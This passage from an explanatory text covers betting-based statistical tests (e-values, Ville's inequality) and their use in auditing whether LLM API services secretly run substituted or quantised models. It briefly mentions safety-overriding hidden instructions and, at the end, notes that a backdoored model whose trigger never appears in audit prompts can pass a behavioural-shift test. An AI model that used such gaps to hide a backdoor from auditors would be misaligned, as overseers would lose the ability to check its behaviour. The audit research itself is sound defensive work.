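The product never reaches 20, the threshold for a level of 0.05, or 100, the threshold for 0.01. A single test of the log score after exactly five steps gave a p-value of 0.0057 for the same actions. The betting test requires more evidence because its guarantee also holds each time the product is checked after later actions.

### Why a true hypothesis rarely loses

Suppose the hypothesis is true. After any history $H$, the expected value of the next ratio is

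$$\sum_{a:\,\pi^*(H)[a]>0} \pi^*(H)[a]\,\frac{r(H)[a]}{\pi^*(H)[a]} \;=\; \sum_{a:\,\pi^*(H)[a]>0} r(H)[a] \;\le\; 1.$$

The hypothesised probabilities cancel, leaving a sum of the rival's probabilities, which cannot exceed 1. The sum is below 1 only if the rival gives some probability to actions that the hypothesis rules out. So no bet the observer can choose makes money on average. Statisticians call a product with this property a *test supermartingale*, or a *test martingale* if the expected ratio is always 1.

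*Ville's inequality*, which Ville published in 1939, limits how often such a product ever becomes large:

$$\Pr\big( W_t \ge 1/\alpha \text{ for some } t \big) \le \alpha.$$

To prove this, suppose the observer stops when the product first reaches $1/\alpha$, or at step $N$ if it hasn't by then. No step raises the product's expected value, so its expected value on stopping is at most 1. The product is at least $1/\alpha$ in every run that reached the threshold, so the probability of reaching it by step $N$ is at most $\alpha$. This is true for every $N$, and so for a record of unlimited length.

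The proof does not assume that the actions are independent or the agent's habits stay the same, and the observer needs no model of the signals or the other agents. Unlike tests based on simulated actions, the betting test keeps its significance level even when an agent's early actions affect its later probabilities, because the expected ratio is at most 1 given any history.

*Betting on Bets* (Arnold, Choe and colleagues, 2026) shows the difference in simulations of a related problem, testing whether one uncertain prospect has any advantage over another. Under continuous monitoring, three established resampling tests rejected a true hypothesis more often than their stated level allowed, while a betting test stayed within its level. When the hypothesis was false, the betting test took no longer on average to reject it than the best of the other three.

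### Log scores as winnings

Taking the logarithm of the product turns it into a sum:

$$\ln W_t = \sum_{\tau=1}^{t} \ln r(H^\tau)[a^\tau] \;-\; \sum_{\tau=1}^{t} \ln \pi^*(H^\tau)[a^\tau].$$

This is the rival's total log score minus the hypothesis's. The betting test therefore compares the hypothesis with the rival, although it rejects a single policy at a stated level.

In a rejection test, strict propriety gave the log score no power against some departures. In a betting test it does give power. If $q$ contains the true probabilities at some history, $p$ the hypothesised ones and $r$ the rival's, the logarithm of the product rises on average by

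$$\sum_a q_a \ln\frac{r_a}{p_a} = D(q\,\|\,p) - D(q\,\|\,r),$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The product tends to grow whenever the rival is closer to the truth than the hypothesis is. It grows fastest when the rival is the truth, because the second divergence is then zero, and the growth rate is positive wherever the hypothesis is wrong. Ramdas and Wang present this as the counterpart of the Neyman–Pearson result on the most powerful test: among all valid bets against a fully specified hypothesis, the ratio of true to hypothesised probability has the highest expected logarithm.

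Dividing $\ln(1/\alpha)$ by the growth rate gives a rough number of steps to rejection. *Bits per Spike as a Betting Game* (Williams, 2026) proposes reporting this number in neuroscience, where researchers usually give the difference between two models' log scores and readers can't easily tell whether that difference is large. In one example, the models predict a mouse neuron's firing rate from the direction of the mouse's head. At $\alpha = 0.05$, rejecting a constant firing rate takes about 120 milliseconds of recording for a strongly tuned neuron and about 11 seconds for a moderately tuned one.

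### A worked example

Suppose the hypothesis gives three actions equal probability at every step, but the agent takes them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A rejection test based on the log score can never detect this. If the rival policy is the true one, the growth rate is

$$0.5\ln 1.5 + 0.3\ln 0.9 + 0.2\ln 0.6 = 0.069$$

per step (in *nats*, the units of natural logarithms). At a level of 0.01, the logarithm of the product has to reach $\ln 100 = 4.61$, which takes about $4.61/0.069 = 67$ steps. The true average is a few steps higher because the product usually jumps past the threshold, and the standard deviation is over 40 steps.

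Testing after every action requires little extra data in this case. A fixed-length test of the same ratio needs about 72 steps for an 80 per cent chance of rejection and about 112 for 95 per cent, while the betting test is certain to reject eventually. Wald's sequential test, which Ramdas and Wang compare with a fixed sample, saves even more data because it also stops early in favour of the hypothesis. To distinguish a fair coin from one that lands heads 60 per cent of the time, with both error rates at 5 per cent, the best fixed-length test needs 280 tosses. Wald's test needs about 138 on average if the coin is fair and 139 if it is not.

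The observer rarely knows the true probabilities, but the rival can learn them. One simple rule adds one half to the number of times the agent has taken each action so far and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the agent has taken action $a$ a total of $n_a$ times in the first $n$ steps, the rival's next prediction is

$$r_a = \frac{n_a + \tfrac12}{n + \tfrac32}.$$

The first prediction is one third for each action. Multiplying together the probabilities that this rival gave to the actions taken produces

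$$\frac{\prod_a \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac32 \cdots (n_a - \tfrac12)}{\tfrac32 \cdot \tfrac52 \cdots (n + \tfrac12)} \;\approx\; \frac1n \prod_a \left(\frac{n_a}{n}\right)^{n_a},$$

where the approximation comes from Stirling's formula and the constants happen to cancel for three actions. The last product is the probability that the observed frequencies themselves would have given to the record, and no fixed mix could have given it more. The learning rival's total log score is therefore about $\ln n$ below that of the best fixed mix in hindsight. This mix beats the true probabilities by 1 on average, because it also fits the chance variation in the record. (Twice its lead has approximately a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, whose mean is 2.) Learning therefore costs about $\ln n - 1$ compared with knowing the truth, and the observer can expect to reject when

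$$0.069\,n - (\ln n - 1) = 4.61,$$

which gives $n \approx 122$. An ordinary chi-squared test of the frequencies needs about 99 steps for an 80 per cent chance of rejection, but the observer must choose that number beforehand and may look only once.

The betting test with the same rival detects the agent that escaped the rejection test of the average log score. That agent escaped by playing with probabilities 0.419, 0.483 and 0.098 when the hypothesis specified 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The growth rate is 0.086 before subtracting the loss from learning, and the betting test needs about 95 steps to detect the agent.

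Other proper scores can supply bets too. If $S$ is a bounded proper score, the observer can multiply the product at each step by

$$1 + \lambda\big( S(r,a) - S(p,a) \big),$$

with $\lambda$ positive but small enough to keep this factor from going below zero. If the hypothesis is true, propriety means that the rival's expected score is no higher, so the expected factor is at most 1. These bets are valid but slower. In the example with a uniform hypothesis, the quadratic score with the best fixed $\lambda$ has a growth rate of 0.017, so rejection takes about 270 steps even if the rival is the truth.

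### What a bad rival costs

A bad rival reduces the test's power, but it cannot cause too many false rejections, because Ville's inequality applies to any rival chosen before the action. If the rival in the example had the probabilities in reverse order, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the logarithm of the product would fall by 0.206 a step on average. After 67 steps the product would typically be about one millionth. Williams saw a milder version of this with a neuron that barely responded to head direction. By its own probabilities, the fitted model should have slowly outscored the constant rate, but on new data it slowly fell behind, which suggests that it had fitted noise in the training data.

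The worst mistake is to give an action probability zero. Suppose the observer tests the even mix on the rock-paper-scissors bot that follows its cycle 90 per cent of the time, using a rival that gives the next move in the cycle probability one. Each correct prediction triples the product, so five in a row are enough to reject the even mix at 0.01. But the bot has a 41 per cent chance of breaking the cycle within those five rounds, in which case the product falls to zero and stays there.

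The observer can avoid this by blending the rival's predictions with the hypothesised ones. An equal blend gives the next move in the cycle a probability of 2/3 and each of the others 1/6. The product then doubles after a correct prediction and halves after a slip. The observer rejects the hypothesised policy once there have been seven more doublings than halvings, which takes 8.75 rounds on average.

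An observer who can't decide between several rivals can divide the starting dollar among them, bet each share according to one rival, and add up the money. An average of valid bets is itself a valid bet. With $K$ rivals and equal shares, the total is always at least $1/K$ of what the observer would have made by betting the whole dollar according to the best rival, so the logarithm of the product is at most $\ln K$ lower than with that rival alone. In the example with a growth rate of 0.069, a second rival adds at most about 10 steps to the wait, and a hundred rivals at most double it. Chugg and colleagues credit Robbins with pioneering this *method of mixtures*. The add-one-half rule is one such mixture, spread over every possible fixed mix of the three actions.

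The rival loses more score when it has more to learn. In rock-paper-scissors, a policy that depends on the previous round has nine situations, and a rival that keeps separate counts for each takes a loss in all nine. Over 900 rounds split evenly among the situations, the total loss is about $9(\ln 100 - 1)$, or 32. For the test to reject the hypothesis at 0.01 by then, the agent's policy must diverge from it by an average of about 0.041 per round.

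Agents that comply for a long time and then change also take a long time to catch. Suppose the agent chooses evenly among three actions for 1,000 steps and then switches to probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A rival that predicts the second mix from the start loses about 70 nats before the switch, then needs about 1,085 more steps to recover and reach the threshold. The observer can instead split the dollar among rivals that start betting at different steps, giving the one that starts at step $s$ a share of $1/(s(s+1))$, so that the shares add up to 1. The rival that starts at step 1,001 gets only about a millionth of a dollar, but it reaches 100 dollars after about 267 steps.

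### E-values as evidence

The ratios in the betting test are examples of *e-values*, which are nonnegative statistics whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. The product of the ratios is also an e-value, whenever the observer stops. Ramdas and Wang note that the idea has been used for most of a century but that the name is only about five years old.

E-values are easy to combine by multiplication. If one observer stops with a product of 8 and another, having seen this, keeps watching the same agent and obtains 15 from the new actions, together they have 120 and can reject at 0.01. P-values can be included after a conversion, although this usually wastes evidence. One valid rule replaces a p-value $p$ with $1/(2\sqrt{p})$, which averages 1 when $p$ is uniform between 0 and 1. An observer who prefers tests based on imperfect scores can therefore divide the record into blocks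 of fixed length, test each block separately, convert the p-values and multiply the results. A p-value of 0.01 converts to only 5, so passing 100 takes three such blocks in a row. Each block's p-value must be valid whatever happened in the earlier blocks.

The method also works for hypotheses that don't fully specify the policy, such as "the bot follows the cycle but slips at some fixed rate below 10 per cent". The observer calculates the product against every policy that fits the description and uses the smallest. If the true policy is among them, the smallest product cannot exceed the product against the true policy, so the guarantee still holds.

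Chugg and colleagues ask whether e-values should count as measures of evidence, and compare them with p-values, likelihood ratios and Bayes factors on 21 criteria from rival schools of statistics. They credit e-values with controlling error rates, letting analysts stop testing at any time and allowing them to test a hypothesis without endorsing an alternative. The main objection they discuss is that two people with the same data and hypothesis can bet differently and so report different amounts of evidence. They reply that p-values and Bayes factors also depend on the analyst's choices, but concede that statisticians agree less on what makes a good e-value than on what makes a good p-value.

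For an observer of an agent, the asymmetry between rejection and support matters more. A small product does not support the hypothesis, since an observer who bets nothing ends with one dollar however the agent behaves. A large product is evidence against the hypothesis, but it does not establish the rival. Chugg and colleagues illustrate this with work by B. Ryabko and Monarev, who found that ordinary file-compression programs could shrink the output of standard random number generators. When the hypothesis is that the bits are fair coin tosses, each bit saved doubles the gambler's money. Saving seven bits therefore rejects fairness at the 0.01 level, but it does not show that the compression program describes how the generator works.

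Every e-value against a fully specified policy nevertheless implies a rival hypothesis. The rival's probability for each possible record is the record's hypothesised probability multiplied by its e-value, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. The e-value is never larger than the ratio of the rival's probability to the hypothesised one. Ramdas and Wang also show that e-values, in their sequential form, can reproduce every test that keeps its level under continuous checking. An observer who tests in this way is therefore always comparing the hypothesis with a rival, even if they never wrote one down.

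### Lowering the threshold

Ville's inequality is often cautious, and the true chance of a false rejection can be well below $\alpha$. de la Peña, Klass and colleagues (2026), in *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values*, account for the difference exactly. If $T$ is the step at which the product first reaches a threshold $b$, and the hypothesis is true, then for any number of steps $N$

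$$1 = b\Pr(T \le N) + V + D + R.$$

$V$ is the expected amount by which the product overshoots the threshold. $D$ is the expected loss from bets whose expected ratio is below 1. $R$ is the expected money still held at step $N$ in runs that have not reached the threshold, with all other runs counting as zero. The proof follows one dollar until the gambler stops. On average, $D$ of it is lost, and the other terms account for the rest. Dropping $V$, $D$ and $R$ gives Ville's inequality, because none of them can be negative.

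An observer who will stop by step $N$ can use this slack. In one example from de la Peña and colleagues, the hypothesis is a fair coin, the rival is a coin with a 0.6 probability of heads, and the observer will toss the coin at most 150 times. With the usual threshold of 20 for a level of 0.05, the chance of a false rejection is only 0.03. $R$ is 0.36, which is also the probability of failing to reject by toss 150 if the rival is true. Lowering the threshold to 13.15 raises the chance of a false rejection to just under 0.05 and the power from 64 to 71 per cent. The gain depends on the rival. When the rival's probability of heads is 0.9 and the limit is 50 tosses, the power is already 99.96 per cent, and lowering the threshold hardly changes it.

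The lower threshold is valid only up to the planned horizon. If the observer may continue forever, the identity implies that the chance of ever reaching $b$ is at most $\Pr(T \le N) + R/b$. A calculation over a finite number of steps can therefore justify a smaller reduction in the threshold that remains valid however long the test runs. In a test of exponentially distributed waiting times, the threshold falls from 20 to 16, and the average number of observations needed falls from 121 to 113.

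These calculations require the distribution of the product under the hypothesis. For a coin, the hypothesis alone determines this distribution, but for a policy that reacts to other agents, it also depends on how those agents would have responded to actions the watched agent never took. An observer without a model of how the other agents respond generally has to keep the threshold at $1/\alpha$.

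## Checking whether a language model is the one claimed

A language model is a policy over *tokens*, which are words and word fragments. The history is the prompt plus all the tokens so far, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Many people pay a company to run a model and receive only the text. The company could save money by running a cheaper model under the same name, or a *quantised* version, which stores the model's internal numbers (its *weights*) in fewer bits and so changes its probabilities slightly. The customer therefore wants to know whether the agent follows the advertised policy.

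Checking a language model is in some ways easier than testing a rock-paper-scissors player. An auditor can send the same prompt repeatedly and collect many answers to one history. If the developer has published the weights, the auditor can also run the model and see its probabilities directly. Otherwise, the auditor has to compare the service's answers with answers from a trusted source, such as the developer's own service. The task is harder in another way because a language model has far more possible answers. Meta's Llama-3 models choose from 128,256 tokens, so there are about $10^{255}$ possible answers of 50 tokens.

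### Comparing two samples of text

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, send the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, then test whether the two sets of answers come from the same distribution. The test needs only text. It uses a measure of how similar two answers are, $k$, and calculates the *maximum mean discrepancy*

$$\mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] + \mathbb{E}[k(z,z')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y,z)],$$

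where $y$ and $y'$ are answers from the trusted copy and $z$ and $z'$ are answers from the service. The discrepancy is zero if the distributions are the same. Whether it is zero only then depends on $k$.

Suppose $k$ is 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise. The discrepancy is then the sum of the squared differences between the two models' probabilities for each answer, which is also the shortfall of a wrong hypothesis under the quadratic score. It is therefore zero only when the two models have the same answer probabilities for the prompts used. But long answers rarely repeat, so a small sample may contain no matches.

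Gao and colleagues got more statistical power by counting the positions at which two answers have the same token. This version compares only how often each token appears at each position. For example, suppose one model answers "red red" or "blue blue" with equal probability, while another picks each word independently. Both use each colour half the time in each position, so the discrepancy is zero, although half of the second model's answers could never come from the first.

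In simulations with 25 prompts, an average of ten answers per prompt and a significance level of 0.05, this test had a median power of 77.4 per cent against quantised versions and versions with a hidden statistical watermark. The results varied greatly between similar models. The test detected 8-bit quantisation 79 per cent of the time for Llama-3 8B but 8 per cent of the time for Llama-3.1 8B, barely more than the false rejection rate.

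In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints, each serving one of four Llama models. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Eleven endpoints deviated from the weights Meta had published. Some deviations were large. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the published model as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. The test does not identify the cause of a deviation.

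*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the same test to three "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. According to the paper, passing the test does not certify a service, because it covers only the samples evaluated. The service could still behave differently on unvisited histories, which here are prompts the auditor never sent.

### Ranking each answer

An auditor who has the claimed model's weights can score each answer with that model's probabilities. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, take one answer per prompt from the service and 100 from a local copy, then compute the fraction of local answers that score lower than the service's. This is a form of the probability integral transform, so the fractions should be spread evenly between 0 and 1 if the service runs the same model.

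Zhu and colleagues note that an ideal score would give every possible answer to a prompt a different value. Evenly spread fractions for that prompt would then imply that the service gave each answer the right probability. They could not build a practical score of this kind, so they compared five candidates and chose the average logarithm of the token ranks, where the most likely next token has rank 1. This score is not ideal, because an answer whose two tokens have ranks 1 and 4 gets the same value as one whose tokens both have rank 2.

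Even an ideal score would not be enough for their test, because the test pools the fractions from different prompts. Suppose the service's answers always rank in the lower half of the local answers for half of the prompts and in the upper half for the rest. The pooled fractions can still be evenly spread, although the service is wrong on every prompt.

Zhu and colleagues simulated a service that takes some of its answers from a quantised model and averaged each test's power over every share of quantised answers, from none to all. Both tests used 100 answers from the service and a significance level of 0.05, so a test that could not distinguish the models would have an average power of about 0.05.

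| Model | 4-bit: rank test | 4-bit: text comparison | 8-bit: rank test | 8-bit: text comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.392 | 0.214 | 0.049 | 0.043 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 0.642 | 0.625 | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.586 | 0.500 | 0.049 | 0.090 |

The rank test did better on 4-bit versions, but neither test reliably detected 8-bit ones. Hidden instructions designed to override a model's safety training were much easier to detect, with an average power of at least 0.858 for the rank test. Zhu and colleagues did not test their method against a provider who knows exactly how it works and tries to evade it.

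### Why honest services fail a test of exact equality

Two honest companies can run the same weights and still produce slightly different probabilities, because computers round their results and the order of additions can change the rounding. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds 100 and 0.4 first, it rounds the result to 100, and adding the other 0.4 leaves it at 100. If it adds 0.4 and 0.4 first, it gets 0.8, and the total of 100.8 rounds to 101.

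Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, explain that the order in which numbers are added depends on the type of chip, the software and how many other requests the server is handling. In an experiment they cite, one prompt was run 1,000 times through the same software and model, always choosing the most likely token, and produced 80 different answers. A rounding error can change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks higher, and the model then continues from different text.

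These differences are often too small for an ordinary audit to detect. When Zhu and colleagues ran their three models on another type of chip, the rank test rejected them in 6 to 9 per cent of trials, close to the 5 per cent expected for identical models. But the hypothesis of exact equality is still false, so a sensitive enough test will reject it given enough data. Karvonen and colleagues estimate that generating a million tokens costs a few dollars, so the data are cheap to collect.

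Software can also cause large differences unrelated to the weights. Zhu and colleagues found that the text comparison rejected one company's version of Mistral 7B in every trial, whereas the rank test rejected it in 19 per cent. The company's software left out the space at the start of each answer. When Zhu and colleagues restored it, the text comparison's rejection rate fell to 21 per cent. The original rejections were correct, since the text did have a different distribution, but a customer worried about a cheaper model would have wrongly concluded that the company was using one.

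### A list of acceptable policies

One solution is to test whether the service follows any policy on a list of acceptable ones. Gao and colleagues accepted both the full-precision weights and a commonly used 16-bit version. They tested the service against each and counted it as deviating only if both tests rejected. If the service uses one of the two versions, the test against that version falsely rejects with probability at most $\alpha$, so the combined rule does too. The combined rule has lower power, because a departure has to be detectable from both versions.

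The longer the list of acceptable configurations, the harder it is to detect a different model. *API-TAIL* (2026) uses 16 to 19 acceptable configurations for each setting. They include different values of the *temperature*, which flattens a model's probabilities when high and sharpens them when low, as well as penalties for repeating words and a default set of instructions. With thresholds that allowed for the whole list, adapted versions of the text comparison and the rank test had no power, in 200 requests with short answers, to detect a service that answered 10 per cent of requests with a different model.

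*API-TAIL* proposes a test that separates the two kinds of difference. It assumes that honest settings make all the answers somewhat more or less surprising to the claimed model, while a substitute makes particular answers very surprising. For an answer with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_L$, the measure of surprise is

$$z = \frac{\sum_t \big( E_t - \ln q_t(y_t) \big)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}},$$

where $q_t$ contains the claimed model's probabilities for token $t$, and $E_t$ and $\sigma_t^2$ are the mean and variance of the log score if the model chose that token. So $z$ is the number of standard deviations by which the answer's log score falls below its expected value. The auditor finds the single temperature at which the values of $z$ for all the answers add up to roughly zero, then counts the answers with $z$ above 3. The service fails if the count exceeds a threshold that each acceptable configuration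 would exceed at most 5 per cent of the time.

This test falsely rejected each of 26 honest endpoints at most 6.9 per cent of the time. With 200 requests and 10 per cent of answers substituted, its power was at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 settings. One of the exceptions was a service that claimed to run Qwen3.8-27B but sometimes used the previous release, Qwen3.6-27B. With ordinary user settings, the test's power was 0.69 when the substituted answers came from one provider but zero when they came from the developer's own platform. Doubling the number of requests did not help in the second case. The test can detect only answers that are improbable under the claimed model, so a different model passes if its answers look typical enough.

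The choice of which configurations to list matters as much as the choice of score. *API-TAIL* includes repetition penalties because real services apply them, including the model developer's own. Without those configurations, the developer's endpoint would have failed the audit.

### Replaying the random choices

Text comparisons need many answers partly because the model chooses its tokens at random. These random choices are private information to an outside observer, like the trader's daily tips. But a generator produces them from a starting number called a *seed*, so an auditor who knows the seed can reproduce the choices and add them to the history.

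Karvonen and colleagues built a test on this idea. In the sampling method they study, the model gives each token $i$ a number $\ell_i$, its *logit*, which is higher for likelier tokens. The software adds a random number $g_i$, multiplied by the temperature $T$, and chooses the token with the highest total:

$$\text{token} = \arg\max_i \,(\ell_i + T g_i).$$

The auditor runs the claimed model on the same text with the same seed and calculates these totals. The score for each token the service returned is that token's total minus the highest total at that position.

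Suppose two tokens have logits of 2.0 and 1.5, the random numbers are 0.1 and 0.9, and the temperature is 1. The totals are 2.1 and 2.4, so the service should return the second token. If it returns the first, the gap is 0.3. A small rounding error can change the choice only when the totals are nearly equal, so it usually produces a tiny gap. Large gaps suggest a different model or different settings.

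Once the seed is part of the history, the hypothesised policy gives one token a probability of 1 at every step. With exact arithmetic, a single wrong token would refute it. In practice, more than 98 per cent of tokens matched when Karvonen and colleagues compared machines running the model as claimed. Their test almost perfectly separated 4-bit quantisation from the normal variation between such machines within 300 tokens. Subtler changes took more tokens to detect, because a slightly altered model often still returns more than 95 per cent of the expected tokens. For two models with 8 billion weights, detecting that a service was storing the model's working memory in 8 bits typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

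An auditor without the seed can use the average log score, which needs roughly five to ten times as many samples to detect changes such as quantisation but can be better at detecting other changes. For a larger Qwen model running on several types of chip, the average log score reliably detected that the temperature was 1.1 instead of 1.0, while the average gap did not. A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more common, which directly lowers the log score. Karvonen and colleagues recommend running several such tests side by side.

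They also had to decide how much variation to tolerate, and set the threshold using scores from honest runs on several combinations of chips and software. With the larger Qwen model, one widely used software package differed from the others about as much as 8-bit storage of the working memory did. They left this package out of the acceptable range for their main results, but said the choice belongs to the user. Including it would have made some real departures undetectable, but excluding it means a company that uses the package may fail the check.

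To run the test, a customer needs the weights, the provider's sampling procedure and a way to set the seed, so customers of a model with secret weights cannot use it. An auditor who asks the service to always choose the most likely token does not need a seed. But like the amended count of hits, this checks only which token is most likely, not the rest of the probabilities.

If the provider also sends a compressed record of the model's internal calculations, two tokens are enough to detect 4-bit quantisation. This record is evidence that the right model processed the text, but it does not show that the model's sampling procedure produced the text.

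### Testing a chosen set of questions

Some audits use only the answers to a few simple questions. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) asked 165 models for one-word answers, such as a random number from 1 to 100, a colour or the result of a coin toss. It used ten tasks in four languages, or 40 questions, and most models answered each question 30 times. Models are poor at choosing at random, and each has its own biases. When asked in English for a number up to 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47.

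Bruckner compares two sets of answers using the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*. If $p$ and $q$ are the answer distributions and $m$ is their average, this is

$$\tfrac12 D(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac12 D(q\,\|\,m),$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here with logarithms to base 2. The result is 0 only when $p = q$ and cannot exceed 1. With unlimited data, it would single out the claimed model's answer probabilities for those 40 questions. It would reveal nothing about how the model writes code or answers a medical question.

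With limited data, even one model's answers differ between samples by chance. The median divergence was 0.140 between two halves of the same model's answers and 0.463 between different models. With the threshold set to make the two error rates equal, Bruckner's procedure rejected 7.3 per cent of genuine models and accepted 7.3 per cent of others. If one endpoint in twenty ran the wrong model, then at these error rates only about 40 per cent of the endpoints that failed the check would be running the wrong model.

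Those error rates come from splitting one model's answers in two, which leaves out most differences between providers. When two providers served the same model, the median divergence was 0.227. In 10 of 34 such pairs, the answers differed more than those of the most similar 5 per cent of pairs of different models. GPT-4's divergence between OpenAI's service and Microsoft's Azure was 0.392. Bruckner points out that updated weights, authorised quantisation or caching could explain such results, and does not present them as evidence of fraud.

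*KBF* (2026) uses questions near the limits of what a model knows. It keeps those that the official service answers consistently and, where useful, those on which a cheaper model disagrees. The method detected all 155 substitutions in its main test and rejected none of the 16 endpoints that ran the right model. Sixteen is a small sample for estimating false rejections, because a test that wrongly rejected 17 per cent of genuine models would still accept all 16 about one time in twenty. The method tests only the model's knowledge, so it would miss any change that doesn't alter the answers to these questions.

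Whether an audit works can depend on the question the auditor asks. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), a service secretly answers a tenth of its requests with a 4-bit version of a small Qwen model. On a question with many plausible answers, the audit flagged each answer from the 4-bit version with probability 0.42, so an auditor would need about 72 queries for a 95 per cent chance of detecting the substitution. On a more predictable question, the probability was 0.06, barely above the false-alarm rate of about 0.05. The audit did not flag small changes in temperature, which it counts as honest.

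*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) tests the answers to each question separately, so that opposite deviations don't cancel, then merges the p-values with the Cauchy rule. The combined test still covers only the questions on the auditor's list.

### Watching one behaviour for change

A regulator may not need an updated model to have the same probabilities as the version it approved, as long as some important behaviour has not changed. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, test this directly. They send each prompt to the approved model and the current one, and rate both answers from 0 to 1 for a behaviour such as toxicity. If the ratings are $b$ and $b'$, the auditor's money in a betting test is multiplied by

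$$\frac{1 + \phi(b) - \phi(b')}{e^{\varepsilon}}.$$

Here $\phi$ is a small neural network that learns from earlier prompts how the two models' ratings differ, and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance. The network's output stays between −½ and ½, so the factor is never negative. Richter and colleagues define the distance between the models as the largest average value of $\phi(b) - \phi(b')$ that any allowed network can produce. If this distance is at most $\varepsilon$, the average of the numerator is at most $1 + \varepsilon$, which never exceeds $e^\varepsilon$. The expected factor is therefore at most 1, and Ville's inequality limits false rejections however often the auditor checks.

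The tolerance makes real changes harder to detect. With $\varepsilon = 0.0038$, dividing each factor by $e^\varepsilon$ lowers the logarithm of the product by 15.2 over 4,000 prompts, and the test rejects at the 0.05 level only if that logarithm reaches 3.0. The test may never detect a change only slightly larger than the tolerance, because the expected value of each factor is then just above 1 but the expected value of its logarithm can be negative, in which case the product tends to shrink.

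Richter and colleagues first tried the test with no tolerance. They fine-tuned three models to remove their safety training and saved ten versions of each. For Llama-3 8B, the test detected even the versions closest to the original in almost 80 per cent of runs, using up to 2,000 prompts. When the model had not changed, the test raised a false alarm in fewer than 5 per cent of runs.

They then chose tolerances by measuring changes that an auditor would accept. The value of 0.0038 is the distance in toxicity ratings that came from changing only the sampling settings of Llama-3 8B. At about that tolerance, the test detected all five versions of the model that they had fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, in every run of 4,000 prompts. In a test of translation quality, they set the tolerance to the difference made by adding worked examples to the prompt. When they replaced Llama-3 with a model designed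 for many languages, the test detected the change in nearly every run after 100 prompts.

This kind of score cannot identify a model, because two models with the same distribution of toxicity ratings get the same score even if they never write the same sentence. The test can also miss a change in the chosen behaviour if the change appears only on rare prompts. Richter and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a particular trigger. If no prompt in the audit contains the trigger, the altered model's ratings can match the original's exactly.
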